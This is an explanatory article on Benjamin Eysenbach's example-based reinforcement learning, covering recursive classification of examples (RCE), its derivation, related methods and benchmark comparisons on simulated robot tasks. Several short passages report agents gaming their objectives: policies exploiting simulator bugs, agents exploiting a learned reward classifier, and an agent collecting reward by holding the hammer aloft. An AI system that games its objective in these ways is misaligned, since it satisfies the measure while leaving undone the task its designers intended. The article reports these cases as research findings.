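# Benjamin Eysenbach on replacing reward functions with examples of success

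## Defining a task by examples of success

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error. People usually define the agent's task with a reward function, a formula that scores each state or action. Example-based control replaces the formula with success examples, which are observations of the world with the task already solved, without the actions that led there. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) named this problem in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* and proposed an algorithm for it, recursive classification of examples (RCE).

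Benjamin Eysenbach did this work as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and a student researcher at Google. He joined Princeton's computer science faculty in September 2023, as Schwarz (2024) reported in *Ben Eysenbach, an expert in reinforcement learning, joins the faculty*.

### A robot hand, a hammer and a nail

A single task can introduce the vocabulary: a simulated robot hand has to pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a board. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) introduced the task, and Eysenbach and colleagues later used it as one of their tests. The Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hammer* documents a more recent version in detail.

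The *state* is the situation at one moment. Here it is 46 numbers, including the angles of the joints, the positions of the palm, hammer and nail, the nail's depth in the board and the force on its head. An *action* is what the agent does next, here a set of 26 target angles for the arm and hand. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An attempt at the hammer task lasts 200 steps, and the agent uses its policy to choose a set of angles at each one.

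Then comes the reward function. Eysenbach (2021), in *Recursive Classification*, the post on Google's research blog that presented the algorithm, describes the usual one for this task as a combination of the distance from hand to hammer, the distance from hammer to nail, and whether the nail is in the board. The version that the Farama Foundation documents has six terms. At each step the agent loses:

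- 0.1 times the distance from the palm to the hammer, in metres;
- the distance from the hammer's head to the nail;
- 10 times the distance from the nail's head to the board;
- 0.01 times a measure of how fast everything is moving.

It gains 2 points while the hammer is more than 4 centimetres up, 25 points when the nail's head is within 2 centimetres of the board, and 75 when it is within 1 centimetre.

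A standard agent maximises the sum of these scores over time, with later scores counting for less. It multiplies a score k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Eysenbach and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their main experiments. At that setting, a 75-point bonus 100 steps away is worth about 27 points now.

The *Q-function* puts these pieces together. It is the expected discounted total of future reward after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, write it as follows for a policy π and a reward r that depends only on the state:

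$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t)\;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Closing the fingers around the hammer's handle earns almost no immediate reward, but its Q-value can still be high because the grip makes the 75-point bonus reachable. An agent with an accurate Q-function for good behaviour can take the available action with the highest Q-value, without explicitly planning ahead.

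### The case against writing the reward by hand

Only the nail terms in that reward describe what the designer wants. Most of the others reward steps toward that goal, such as moving to the hammer, lifting it and carrying it to the nail. Practitioners call this reward shaping. Rajeswaran and colleagues used it because learning mostly failed when they rewarded only task completion, except on in-hand manipulation. With shaping, some of the algorithms began to learn, but the objective now included the designers' own ideas about how to hammer, and the resulting policies often moved in unnatural-looking ways.

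Eysenbach objects that writing a reward function is tedious and takes someone who can program and who knows how such functions go wrong. He also argues that some goals cannot be expressed as a formula. His examples in the blog post are whether a room is clean and whether a door is "sufficiently shut". Few people could write down the quantity a robot should maximise to produce a clean room, though most can recognise one.

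He also points out that a task may be easy to describe but hard to measure, so the user has to add sensors to the robot's surroundings. The hammer simulation needs no sensor because the computer knows the nail's depth exactly, but on a real workbench something would have to measure it. Success examples remove only part of this burden. In the 2021 hammer experiment, they replaced the reward formula, but the agent still needed the depth measurement because the examples were observations in the same format as its own, including nail depth. The benefit is clearer when the robot works from camera images, because it can photograph the finished job with the camera it already has.

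These complaints draw on an analogy with supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled data. A car detector and an aeroplane detector may use the same loss function, the formula that measures errors during training, but they learn to detect different things because they are trained on different photographs. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this may be why supervised learning has spread to so many fields, while reinforcement learning has arguably stayed with tasks whose success users can express mathematically. They ask whether data could define the task in reinforcement learning too.

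The analogy works well for specifying the task but less well for learning it. Each photograph in a car detector's training set is labeled with the correct answer, whereas a success example shows only a good final state, not whether any earlier grip or swing was a good idea. Hatch and colleagues accordingly divide the agent's work into finding out what the examples have in common and learning how to bring about such an outcome.

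All of this is an argument about ease of use. Eysenbach and his co-authors wanted people without training in reward design to be able to teach robots, and they did not claim that examples make an agent safe or guarantee that it pursues what its user intended. The argument about saving labour is also weaker now that language models have begun to write reward functions for robot hands. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the practice to a real hand that rotates objects using touch sensors. This automation helps less with the clean room, because a formula from a language model still needs quantities that the robot can measure.

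Eysenbach's aim has changed little. In *Without feedback, AI systems learn to explore* (Schwarz, 2025), he complained that users have to write dozens of lines of code to tell a machine when it is 20% or 30% of the way to its goal. He wants them to be able to say "Here's where we want you to go" and leave the route to the agent. He was discussing a newer method, developed with Grace Liu and Michael Tang, in which simulated robots received a single difficult goal and no other feedback.

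### What the person supplies

People can convey a task in several ways, including writing a reward function, providing examples of success, giving demonstrations, and choosing between pairs of behaviours or answers, which is the basis of preference learning. Each method requires something different from the person.

| Kind of supervision | What the person supplies | What the person must be able to do |
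|---|---|---|
| Reward design | A formula that scores states or actions | Express success, and often progress towards it, in measurable quantities |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of the task from start to finish, usually with the actions | Perform the task, or steer the robot through it |
| Preference comparisons | Choices between pairs of behaviours or answers | Judge which of the two is better |
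| Success examples | Observations of the task already solved, without actions | Recognise, arrange or find a finished state |

The last row requires no knowledge of how to do the task. A user can set up the finished state with both arms, even if the robot has only one. They can also find pictures of it online or buy the product the robot is supposed to learn to build. Eysenbach adds in the blog post that the user can be "quite bad" at the task, as long as they can look back over their attempts and pick out the few moments when they solved it.

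In the 2021 experiments, one task was to clear an object off a table. The researchers made the success examples by deleting the object from the simulation and putting the gripper in a random position. A robot can't delete an object, so these examples gave no hint of how to clear the table. For a drawer-opening task, the researchers set the drawer to various open positions and placed the gripper on the handle.

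The hammer task is a less pure case, although Eysenbach used it to present the idea. The team drew the success examples at random from the last 50 observations of each recorded demonstration, so somebody had already driven the nail. RCE received none of the demonstrators' actions and none of the earlier stages, so the agent had to discover the hammering for itself. But the experiment is no evidence that a person who could not do the task could have supplied the examples. The blog post refers to "only a few observations", but the team gave the agent 200 for each of the paper's main tasks.

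### The formal problem

The standard setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Eysenbach and colleagues keep everything except the reward, which they replace with a set of success examples, $\mathcal{S}^*$. They treat these examples as samples from the states in which the task is solved. The agent learns what to aim for from the examples and how the world responds to actions from a record of transitions between states.

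Let $e_t$ equal 1 if the task is solved at time t and 0 otherwise. The probability that a state solves the task is then $p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t)$. Using a probability leaves room for doubtful cases, such as a door that is open by a finger's width. The agent cares about success in the future as well as in the present, so the definition averages over future moments and gives the moment k steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. These weights add up to 1, which makes the result a probability again:

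$$p^{\pi}(e_{t+} = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\; p^{\pi}(e_{t+k} = 1 \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The subscript $t+$ stands for a random future moment, chosen with those weights. Example-based control is the problem of finding the policy that makes this discounted probability of future success as high as possible, averaged over the starting states $s_1$ and the policy's first actions $a_1$:

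$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_1,\,a_1}\left[\,p^{\pi}(e_{t+}=1 \mid s_1, a_1)\,\right]$$

Suppose γ = 0.99 and a state with the nail fully in certainly solves the task. A policy that gets the nail in after 50 steps and keeps it there scores 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If it takes 100 steps, the score is about 0.37. If the nail goes in at step 50 but comes out one step later, the score is only about 0.006. Policies therefore score higher when they solve the task soon and keep it solved, even though the user hasn't specified either requirement.

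Eysenbach and colleagues point out that their objective is equivalent to the standard one with $p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t)$ as the reward. Nobody can compute that reward, because the user has supplied samples of solved states but no probabilities. Earlier methods first learned a reward function from such samples and then trained a policy on it, whereas RCE skips learning the reward function. The samples alone do not determine the probabilities, so any method also needs an assumption about how the user obtained the samples.

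Given such an assumption, examples can express any non-negative reward over states. Hatch and colleagues observe that one can build a matching example-based problem by choosing success examples from the recorded states with a frequency proportional to their reward. Conversely, any set of success examples a user assembles implicitly defines a reward function.

With a single example, the problem reduces to goal-reaching, in which the agent tries to reach one particular state. Schwarz describes such a case from Eysenbach's research, in which a person shows the robot one picture of a set dining table. A single example does not distinguish the features that matter from incidental ones. In the hammer task, for instance, the board's height varies randomly between attempts, from 0.1 to 0.25 on the simulation's scale. If the example shows the board at 0.15, the agent cannot reach that state when the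 board is at 0.22, however well it hammers.

By comparing several examples in which the nail is in the board but the board's height varies, the agent can learn that the nail matters and the height does not. Hatch and colleagues make the same point with laundry. If the clothes in every example are folded but differ in colour, the task is folding and colour is irrelevant. In one of the 2021 image experiments, the robot had to reach for an object whose size changed with every attempt. The robot could not resize the object, so it could never reproduce an earlier success example exactly and needed a more general idea of success. That idea has to come from how the agent's neural network, trained on the examples, treats states it has never seen, because the formal definition does not supply it.

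## How recursive classification of examples works

An agent practising hammering soon collects many thousands of transitions in its *replay buffer*, the stored record of its experience. Each transition contains a state, the action the agent took and the state that followed, but no label for whether the action helped. Eysenbach explains in his blog post that such labels would make the problem ordinary supervised learning, because one could train a classifier to tell actions that led to success from actions that led to failure. RCE trains such a classifier by inferring the missing labels from the classifier's own predictions for the next time step.

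### From classifier output to probability

The classifier C(s, a) takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Eysenbach and colleagues define it using an imaginary training set with two groups of state-action pairs. The positive group, labeled 1, contains pairs that later led to success. The random group, labeled 0, contains pairs from all the agent's experience, whether or not success followed. The positive group has a total weight of $p(e_{t+}=1)$, the overall chance of future success, and the random group has a total weight of 1.

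These weights look odd, but they give the output a simple meaning. If a classifier meets the same input with total weight u under label 1 and total weight v under label 0, its best output is u/(u + v), so C/(1−C) equals u/v. For a given pair, v is $p(s,a)$, the pair's share of all experience. Bayes' rule gives u:

$$p^{\pi}(s,a \mid e_{t+}=1)\,p(e_{t+}=1) = p^{\pi}(e_{t+}=1 \mid s,a)\,p(s,a)$$

Dividing u by v cancels $p(s,a)$ and leaves the discounted probability of future success, which is the quantity that example-based control asks the agent to maximise:

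$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = p^{\pi}(e_{t+}=1 \mid s,a)$$

The left-hand side is the *success ratio*. Suppose that one way of gripping the hammer makes up 2% of the agent's experience and has a discounted success probability of one half. Its weight is 0.01 in the positive pile and 0.02 in the random pile, so C is 1/3 and the success ratio is 0.5. A grip that was certain to succeed would have equal weight in both piles, so C would be 0.5 rather than 1.

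### Deriving the loss

With both piles available, training would consist of maximising this expression:

$$p(e_{t+}=1)\,\mathbb{E}_{p(s,a\mid e_{t+}=1)}[\log C(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{p(s,a)}[\log(1-C(s,a))]$$

Nobody can draw samples from the positive pile, because that would require the missing labels. Eysenbach and colleagues get round this in three steps. They begin by factoring the unavailable distribution with Bayes' rule, as above, so that every sample comes from ordinary experience:

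$$\mathbb{E}_{p(s,a)}\left[\,p^{\pi}(e_{t+}=1\mid s,a)\log C(s,a) + \log(1-C(s,a))\right]$$

The samples are now available, but the weight on log C is the very probability that the classifier is supposed to learn. So they split that probability into success now and success later:

$$p^{\pi}(e_{t+}=1\mid s_t,a_t) = (1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[p^{\pi}(e_{t+}=1\mid s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

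The success examples account for the probability that the task is solved at the current step. Because states that solve the task appear among the examples, averaging log C over the examples can replace averaging it over all experience, weighted by $p(e_t=1\mid s_t)$. The two averages agree up to a constant if the user's state distribution matches that of the replay buffer.

For "later", they use the classifier itself. If it is accurate, its success ratio at the next step is the probability they need. They call the expected value of that ratio w, taken over the actions the policy might choose next:

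$$w = \mathbb{E}_{a_{t+1}\sim\pi}\left[\frac{C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}{1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}\right]$$

The result is an objective that the agent can compute from the data it has:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success examples}}[\log C] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{transitions}}\left[\gamma w\log C + \log(1-C)\right]$$

Eysenbach and colleagues call this a loss, although in this form the agent maximises it. Each part moves the classifier's output in its own way:

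- (1−γ) log C raises the output on the success examples.
- log(1−C) lowers the output on every stored transition.
- γw log C raises the output on a stored transition again, by more when the next step looks promising.

The two parts that apply to transitions combine to give each transition a training label of γw/(1+γw) and a weight of 1+γw. A firm grip on the hammer gets a high label if the classifier already rates the next state highly. Estimating one prediction from a later one is called bootstrapping, and Q-learning, the standard way to learn a Q-function, also uses it.

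### The training loop

The agent starts with the success examples, an untrained policy, an untrained classifier and a replay buffer. It then repeats these steps:

1. It makes an attempt with its current policy and adds the transitions to the buffer.
2. It draws a batch of success examples and uses the policy to choose an action for each.
3. It draws a batch of stored transitions and uses the policy to choose an action in each next state.
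4. It computes w for each transition from the classifier's output for that next state and action.
5. It adjusts the classifier to fit the labels: 1 for the success examples and γw/(1+γw) for the transitions.
6. It adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher C.

Old transitions stay useful as the policy changes because they record how the world responded to an action, which doesn't depend on why the agent chose it. The current policy supplies the next action. Eysenbach and colleagues built RCE on soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that trains a Q-function and a policy together. They replaced the formula for training the Q-function and kept most of the rest.

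### A chain of three states

Consider a task with three states, called start, middle and solved. The agent moves from start to middle and from middle to solved, where it stays. Let γ be 0.9.

In the solved state, immediate success contributes 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to the success ratio, and future success contributes 0.9 times that same ratio, so the ratio must be 1. The middle state has no immediate success, so its ratio is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the ratio for the start is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Converting each ratio R to an output with C = R/(1+R) gives about 0.448 for the start, 0.474 for the middle and 0.5 for the solved state.

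The loss above doesn't quite produce these numbers. In the appendix, Eysenbach and colleagues derive a version that multiplies the success-example term by a constant, $p_U(e_t=1)$, which is the fraction of the user's time spent in solved states. The loss in the main text, which the algorithm uses, omits this constant.

Suppose the solved state fills 10% of the replay buffer and every success example shows that state. Label 1 then has a weight of 0.1 from the examples plus 0.1 × 0.9 × R from the transitions, and label 0 has a weight of 0.1. The ratio R must equal the first weight divided by the second, so R = 1 + 0.9R, which gives R = 10. Restoring the constant, which is 0.1 here, brings R back to 1. Without it, the other two states also get wrong values, because their labels come from the solved state.

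| State | Ratio with the constant | Output C | Ratio without it | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.81 | 0.448 | 8.1 | 0.890 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.474 | 9 | 0.900 |
| Solved | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.909 |

A probability cannot be 10, but the states are still in the same order, and an agent needs only the order to pick its best action. The scale also shifts during training. If the agent improves until the solved state fills half the buffer, the top ratio falls from 10 to 2 even though the task has not changed.

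True probabilities would keep C at or below 0.5, so in one unsuccessful experiment the team capped the classifier's output at 0.5. They saw no noticeable change in performance, which is consistent with the chain example. There, the cap would hold the solved state's ratio at 1 and return the others to their correct values of 0.9 and 0.81, but the agent would choose the same actions as before.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's predictions "are not well calibrated" even when the policies work, and compare this to the known miscalibration of Q-functions. The missing constant would cause miscalibration even in a perfectly trained classifier, and a neural network adds further errors. A robot can still use C to choose between two grips, but its operator cannot infer from a value of 0.47 how likely the job is to succeed.

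### What the proofs cover

Putting the success ratio into the now-and-later equation gives the paper's central theoretical result:

$$\frac{C(s_t,a_t)}{1-C(s_t,a_t)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}{1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}\right]$$

This has the form of a Bellman equation, which in ordinary reinforcement learning sets the Q-value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q-value at the next step. Here the success ratio replaces the Q-value, and $(1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t)$ replaces the reward.

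Eysenbach and colleagues use the match to prove that RCE converges in the tabular setting, where the classifier is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. They show that RCE's expected updates in this setting are the same as those of value iteration, which is known to converge. Value iteration is a classic procedure that applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle.

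In the chain, if every ratio starts at 0, the first sweep raises the solved state's ratio to 0.1 and leaves the others at 0. The second sweep raises the solved state to 0.19 and the middle state to 0.09. The start stays at 0 until the third sweep, which raises it to 0.081. Nonzero ratios therefore spread back one step per sweep. Each sweep also removes a tenth of the remaining error in the solved state's ratio, which comes within 1% of its final value after 44 sweeps.

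Eysenbach and his coauthors also prove that if the classifier C is exactly right for the current policy, then a new policy that always takes the action with the highest C is at least as likely to solve the task as the current one.

Neither proof covers the hammer task. Its states are continuous, so no table could list them, and the agent has to use a neural network, in which correcting one estimate changes others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how estimates can grow without limit when such approximation is combined with bootstrapping and data from a different policy. A classic counterexample shows this happening in a very small problem with no neural network. RCE combines all three ingredients. The analysis also assumes a fixed set of transitions, but the agent in the experiments kept adding new ones.

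RCE's labels offer some protection against overrating unfamiliar states. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) point out that a transition's label, γw/(1+γw), can never exceed the label of 1 given to success examples. They found that an example-based method without this limit, which trained its Q-function on squared errors, rated some unfamiliar situations, such as gripping two blocks at once, above the success examples. The robot then pursued those situations instead of the goal. However, the limit applies only to RCE's labels, so the network's predictions for unfamiliar states may still be inaccurate.

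### The reward that nobody wrote

The equivalence with value iteration also clarifies what "replacing rewards" means. RCE maximises a reward, $(1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t)$, although nobody wrote it down and no separate model learned it. This is its *implicit reward*. Eysenbach and colleagues show how to recover it from the classifier by rearranging the Bellman equation:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \frac{C(s_t,a_t)}{1-C(s_t,a_t)} - \gamma\,\frac{C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}{1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}$$

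In the chain, the reward is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 at the start, 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 in the middle, and 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 in the solved state. Without the constant, the reward is 1 in the solved state and still 0 in the others. Either way, the agent is rewarded only for being in the solved state, as it would be with a very simple hand-written reward function.

Hatch and colleagues later made the unknown scale explicit by writing the reward as $r(s) = c\,p_*(s)/p_\tau(s)$, where $p_*$ is how often a state appears among the success examples, $p_\tau$ is how often it appears in the recorded experience, and $c$ is an unspecified positive constant. Their method recovers Q-values only up to that constant.

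With a real network, the recovered reward also contains the classifier's errors, so it will generally differ from zero even in states where the task is not solved. Eysenbach and colleagues tried pushing the reward towards zero, or into the range from 0 to 1, and saw no benefit. Without a reward model, the user has no extra training stage to tune or debug, but the agent still has an objective, which can be wrong.

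### Choices that mattered in practice

In the chain, news of success travelled back one step per sweep. That is slow when an attempt lasts 150 or 200 steps, so the team gave each transition the average of two labels, one based on the next step and the other on the state ten steps later:

$$y = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma w^{(t)}}{1+\gamma w^{(t)}} + \frac{\gamma^{10} w^{(t+10)}}{1+\gamma^{10} w^{(t+10)}}\right)$$

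This substantially improved results on pushing an object and opening a drawer, and helped a little on a reaching task. The ten-step label is approximate because it ignores any success during the ten steps and uses the recorded actions even if the current policy would have chosen differently.

*Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives some theoretical support for looking further ahead. It proves that n-step TD methods of this kind converge once the number of steps is large enough. The proof applies to linear approximation, so it doesn't extend to RCE's neural networks, and it doesn't show that ten steps are enough.

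A second choice was how to select actions for the success examples, which come without them, because the classifier needs an action as input. The derivation calls for actions typical of all the past policies that filled the buffer, but the team sampled them from the current policy instead. To test this, they trained another network to imitate the actions in the buffer and sampled from that. Using the current policy worked at least as well.

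Soft actor-critic trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller of their estimates, a common guard against overestimation. In the bin picking task, where a robot arm moves an object into a target bin, the classifier's predictions were too small, so the team used the larger of the two instead, which substantially improved performance. They could measure the improvement because the simulated task came with a way of scoring results. Someone with only success examples would have had to notice the problem by watching the robot.

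Most other settings mattered less. Performance was about the same for discount factors from 0.95 to 0.998 and worse at 0.9 and 0.999. The poor result at 0.9 is unsurprising, since success 100 steps away then counts for less than 1/30,000 of its full value. The method often worked with fewer than the usual 200 examples, with 100 enough for reaching, 20 for pushing and one for opening the drawer. The team also tried giving the classifier states from the start of an attempt as examples of failure, which made little difference to hammering and made door opening worse.

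### The link to C-learning

The recursive classifier came from an earlier method that Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) developed in *C-Learning* for agents that can be told to reach any state. That method's classifier takes a third input, a candidate future state, and predicts whether that state comes from the agent's future or was drawn at random. The agent's own next states serve as positive examples, so it can learn without a person supplying anything.

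Eysenbach and his coauthors turned to classification because rewarding an agent only for matching a goal exactly doesn't work in continuous states. If the agent's movements involve any randomness, its chance of an exact match is zero, and so is every Q-value. A classifier can instead estimate how densely the agent's future states cluster around the goal. In one test, C-learning's estimated densities added up to 1, as densities should, while those from Q-learning added up to less. Dropping the constant from RCE removed this calibration.

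Eysenbach and his co-authors first tried to solve example-based control by adapting C-learning to use success examples. On the pushing task, where the return measured how far the puck moved towards its target, the adapted version achieved a return of about 0.07, against 0.2 for RCE. That poor result led them to design a new method.

Later work on goal-reaching has often kept the classifier but dropped the recursion. In contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach helped to introduce in 2022, the classifier compares states that the agent later reached with random ones. *PRTS* (2026) adopts this approach and notes that it avoids the errors of bootstrapping. Hatch and colleagues applied it to success examples, but their method estimates outcomes for the policy that collected the data, so it can improve on that policy only once and cannot guarantee the best one. TD InfoNCE, a 2024 method,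 brings back bootstrapping. According to *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it can join parts of different recorded attempts into a route that the agent never took as a whole.

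## Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, and the test results

The main alternatives to RCE are two-stage methods, which first infer a reward function from a person's data and then train a policy using that reward. When the data are demonstrations, this is called inverse reinforcement learning.

### Inferring a reward first

Demonstrations do not determine a single reward function, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed AIRL, a method for finding a reward function that still works when the environment changes.

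AIRL alternates between two kinds of training. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's, and the policy learns to produce transitions that look like the expert's. The discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,s')}}{e^{f(s,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The policy's reward is log D − log(1−D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Within f, the function g scores the state, and the two h terms account for reward shaping, which can speed up learning without changing which policy is best in the original environment.

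Shaping can mislead an agent once the environment changes. For example, an agent in the three-state chain from the previous section, with γ = 0.9, might have two buttons, "forward" and "wait". One reward that fits an expert who always presses "forward" gives 0 for that button everywhere, −0.081 for waiting at the start and −0.09 for waiting in the middle. If the buttons then swap effects, an agent that maximises this reward keeps pressing "forward" and never leaves the start. An agent given a reward of 0.1 for being in the solved state would still learn to reach it.

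AIRL therefore keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues proved that g matches the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. In their experiments, AIRL did about as well as GAIL, an earlier imitation method, when the environment stayed the same and much better when it changed.

A year later, in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) adapted the approach for users who can show the desired result but not how to reach it. Their method, VICE, treats the task as an event, such as the nail being in the board. The user chooses whether the event should happen at every step, at one particular step or at least once. The first choice corresponds to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and needs full demonstrations, while the other two need only final states.

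That choice can change what counts as success. The earlier attempt in which the nail came out after one step scored only about 0.006 under RCE's objective, but it fully satisfies the "at least once" version.

A simpler method would train a classifier once to recognise solved states and use its output as the reward. Fu and colleagues warn that an agent can exploit such a classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. VICE keeps retraining its classifier on the agent's latest behaviour, so states it wrongly classifies as solved in one round become negative examples in the next.

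### What RCE removes and what it gives up

RCE removes the reward classifier and the choices that come with it. These choices include the loss function, the size of a penalty on the classifier's gradients, and the treatment of states at the end of an attempt, all of which Eysenbach and colleagues list as settings for their comparison methods. RCE has its own settings, including the ten-step labels.

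RCE does not produce a separate reward function that someone could inspect or reuse. An engineer can evaluate AIRL's reward function g in different states, check that it is high when the nail is in, and train a new policy on it after a change to the robot. RCE's implicit reward is harder to use this way because it contains the classifier's errors. A second robot with the same kind of observations could reuse the success examples, but it would have to learn again what they have in common.

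*SQIL* (2019) introduced a method for imitating demonstrations that also skips the reward model, but uses constant rewards instead of RCE's recursive classifier. States from the demonstrations get a reward of 1, all other states get 0, and an ordinary Q-learning algorithm learns from these rewards. When given success examples instead of demonstrations, SQIL closely resembles RCE. They differ mainly in the loss, since SQIL fits a Q-function by minimising squared errors, while RCE trains a classifier with the labels and weights described earlier.

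Eysenbach and colleagues compared RCE with the following methods, giving each of them only success examples.

| Method | How it turns examples into a training signal |
|---|---|
| AIRL and VICE | A discriminator separates the examples from the agent's states, and its output supplies the reward |
| DAC | As in AIRL, but the agent also learns from older stored experience |
| ORIL and PURL | A reward classifier allows for some successes among the unlabelled states |
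| SQIL | Examples get a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0 |
| RCE | A classifier predicts future success, with no separate reward |

### The 2021 tests

The main tests used seven simulated tasks. In five of them, a Sawyer robot arm opened a drawer, pushed a puck, lifted an object, closed a box or moved an object into a bin. In the other two, the robot hand opened a door or hammered the nail. Each method received 200 success examples per task, and the team ran each experiment with five random seeds. They scored the arm mainly by how far it moved the object in the right direction, and the hand by the tasks' standard reward functions, which no method used during training.

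RCE performed best on all seven tasks and was the only method to make any progress on hammering and bin picking. SQIL was the best of the other methods, but it made progress only on the two easiest tasks, where it learned more slowly than RCE and had lower final performance. The team checked that the other methods worked at all by confirming that each could solve a very simple reaching task.

Two features of the design favoured RCE. The team picked the hardest tasks that at least one method could learn, which left out any task on which every method failed, including RCE. They also adjusted RCE specifically for bin picking and list no matching adjustment for the other methods.

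The comparison with SQIL has a more serious problem, because RCE used ten-step labels and SQIL did not. Those labels had substantially improved RCE on some tasks, so the 2021 results cannot show how much of the gap between the two methods is due to the loss and how much is due to looking ten steps ahead.

In three further tasks the agents worked from camera images. All the methods made some progress on reaching for an object whose position or size varied, though RCE learned fastest. Only RCE made progress on clearing an object off the table. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that RCE learns faster because it has no reward model, and they point out that SQIL, which also has none, beat RCE's other competitors on these tasks. Every method failed on image versions of the seven main tasks.

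RCE also did poorly with states drawn at random from whole expert demonstrations, as did SQIL, even though its designers had intended it for demonstrations. Ablett and colleagues later found that adding demonstration data to their own example-based method lowered its peak performance. They suggest that the agent has less reason to finish because it earns as much for reaching a halfway state. In the hammer task, an agent could collect the reward by holding the hammer in the air.

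### An independent test reverses the ranking

Ablett and colleagues tested example-based methods on 19 simulated tasks and two tasks with a real robot. The simulated tasks included the Sawyer and robot-hand tasks from 2021. They added modified hand tasks because policies had exploited simulator bugs in the originals. They also used a simulated Panda arm to stack blocks and to insert a block into a slot with less than a millimetre to spare.

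SQIL clearly beat the other existing methods and outperformed RCE in almost every case. This contradicts the 2021 result, so Ablett and colleagues looked for the cause in Eysenbach and colleagues' code. The SQIL in that code used a classification loss instead of the original squared errors, and it lacked multi-step returns, which let a method learn from several steps ahead. When Ablett and colleagues added multi-step returns, this version of SQIL performed almost identically to RCE.

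This is the best-controlled comparison available, because both methods ran in the same code on the 2021 tasks. It suggests that most of RCE's advantage over SQIL came from looking further ahead, and that RCE's special labels and weights contributed little.

The evidence that SQIL is better than RCE is less clear. Ablett and colleagues' version of SQIL used squared errors and did better on average than either classification method, but they had also changed its reward for ordinary states from 0 to −1, which improved performance. On the Sawyer tasks, they gave every method three successive observations instead of one and added the gripper's position. They used multi-step returns for all methods on the Sawyer and hand tasks, so these gave SQIL no special advantage. A fault in their version of RCE probably doesn't explain the result either, because the original code did no better.

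The results only partly support the idea that a separate reward model hurts an agent's performance. SQIL beat DAC, which trains such a model. But when the team added practice tasks and their value penalty to both methods, DAC eventually performed about as well as SQIL. RCE with practice tasks often did far worse than either.

### Practice tasks and a cap on values

The practice tasks are part of VPACE, the new method that Ablett and colleagues built on SQIL. It addresses a problem that all example-based methods share. A picture of a loaded dishwasher doesn't show the long series of actions needed to load it, so an agent may explore for a very long time before it comes near success.

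VPACE gives the agent auxiliary tasks such as reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. Each has its own success examples, policy and Q-function. During an attempt, a scheduler switches between these policies and the one for the main task, so the robot might reach for a block, lift it and then try to stack it. All the experience goes into one replay buffer, and every policy learns from it. After training, the robot uses only the main policy.

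The extra variety worsens the overestimation described earlier, because the Q-function has to rate many more unusual situations. On the Panda tasks, performance deteriorated as training continued. VPACE counters this with a penalty on any value outside a plausible range:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(Q(s,a)-Q_{\max},0)^2 + \max(Q_{\min}-Q(s,a),0)^2\right]$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ is the average value that the agent currently assigns to the success examples, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible total reward. No ordinary situation should be worth more than having finished the task. If the success examples average 8 and the agent assigns 9.5 to gripping two blocks at once, the excess is 1.5. With the team's setting of λ = 10, that adds 22.5 to the loss. Settings of 1 and 100 worked equally well. The penalty stabilised learning on the harder Panda tasks but made little difference on the Sawyer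 and hand tasks.

VPACE solved all the main tasks consistently. On the two hardest Panda tasks, it also beat an agent that received the true reward for success but no examples, which never completed either task. Cutting the examples from 200 to 10 per task made VPACE much worse at inserting blocks, but it still stacked blocks far better than the other methods did with 200.

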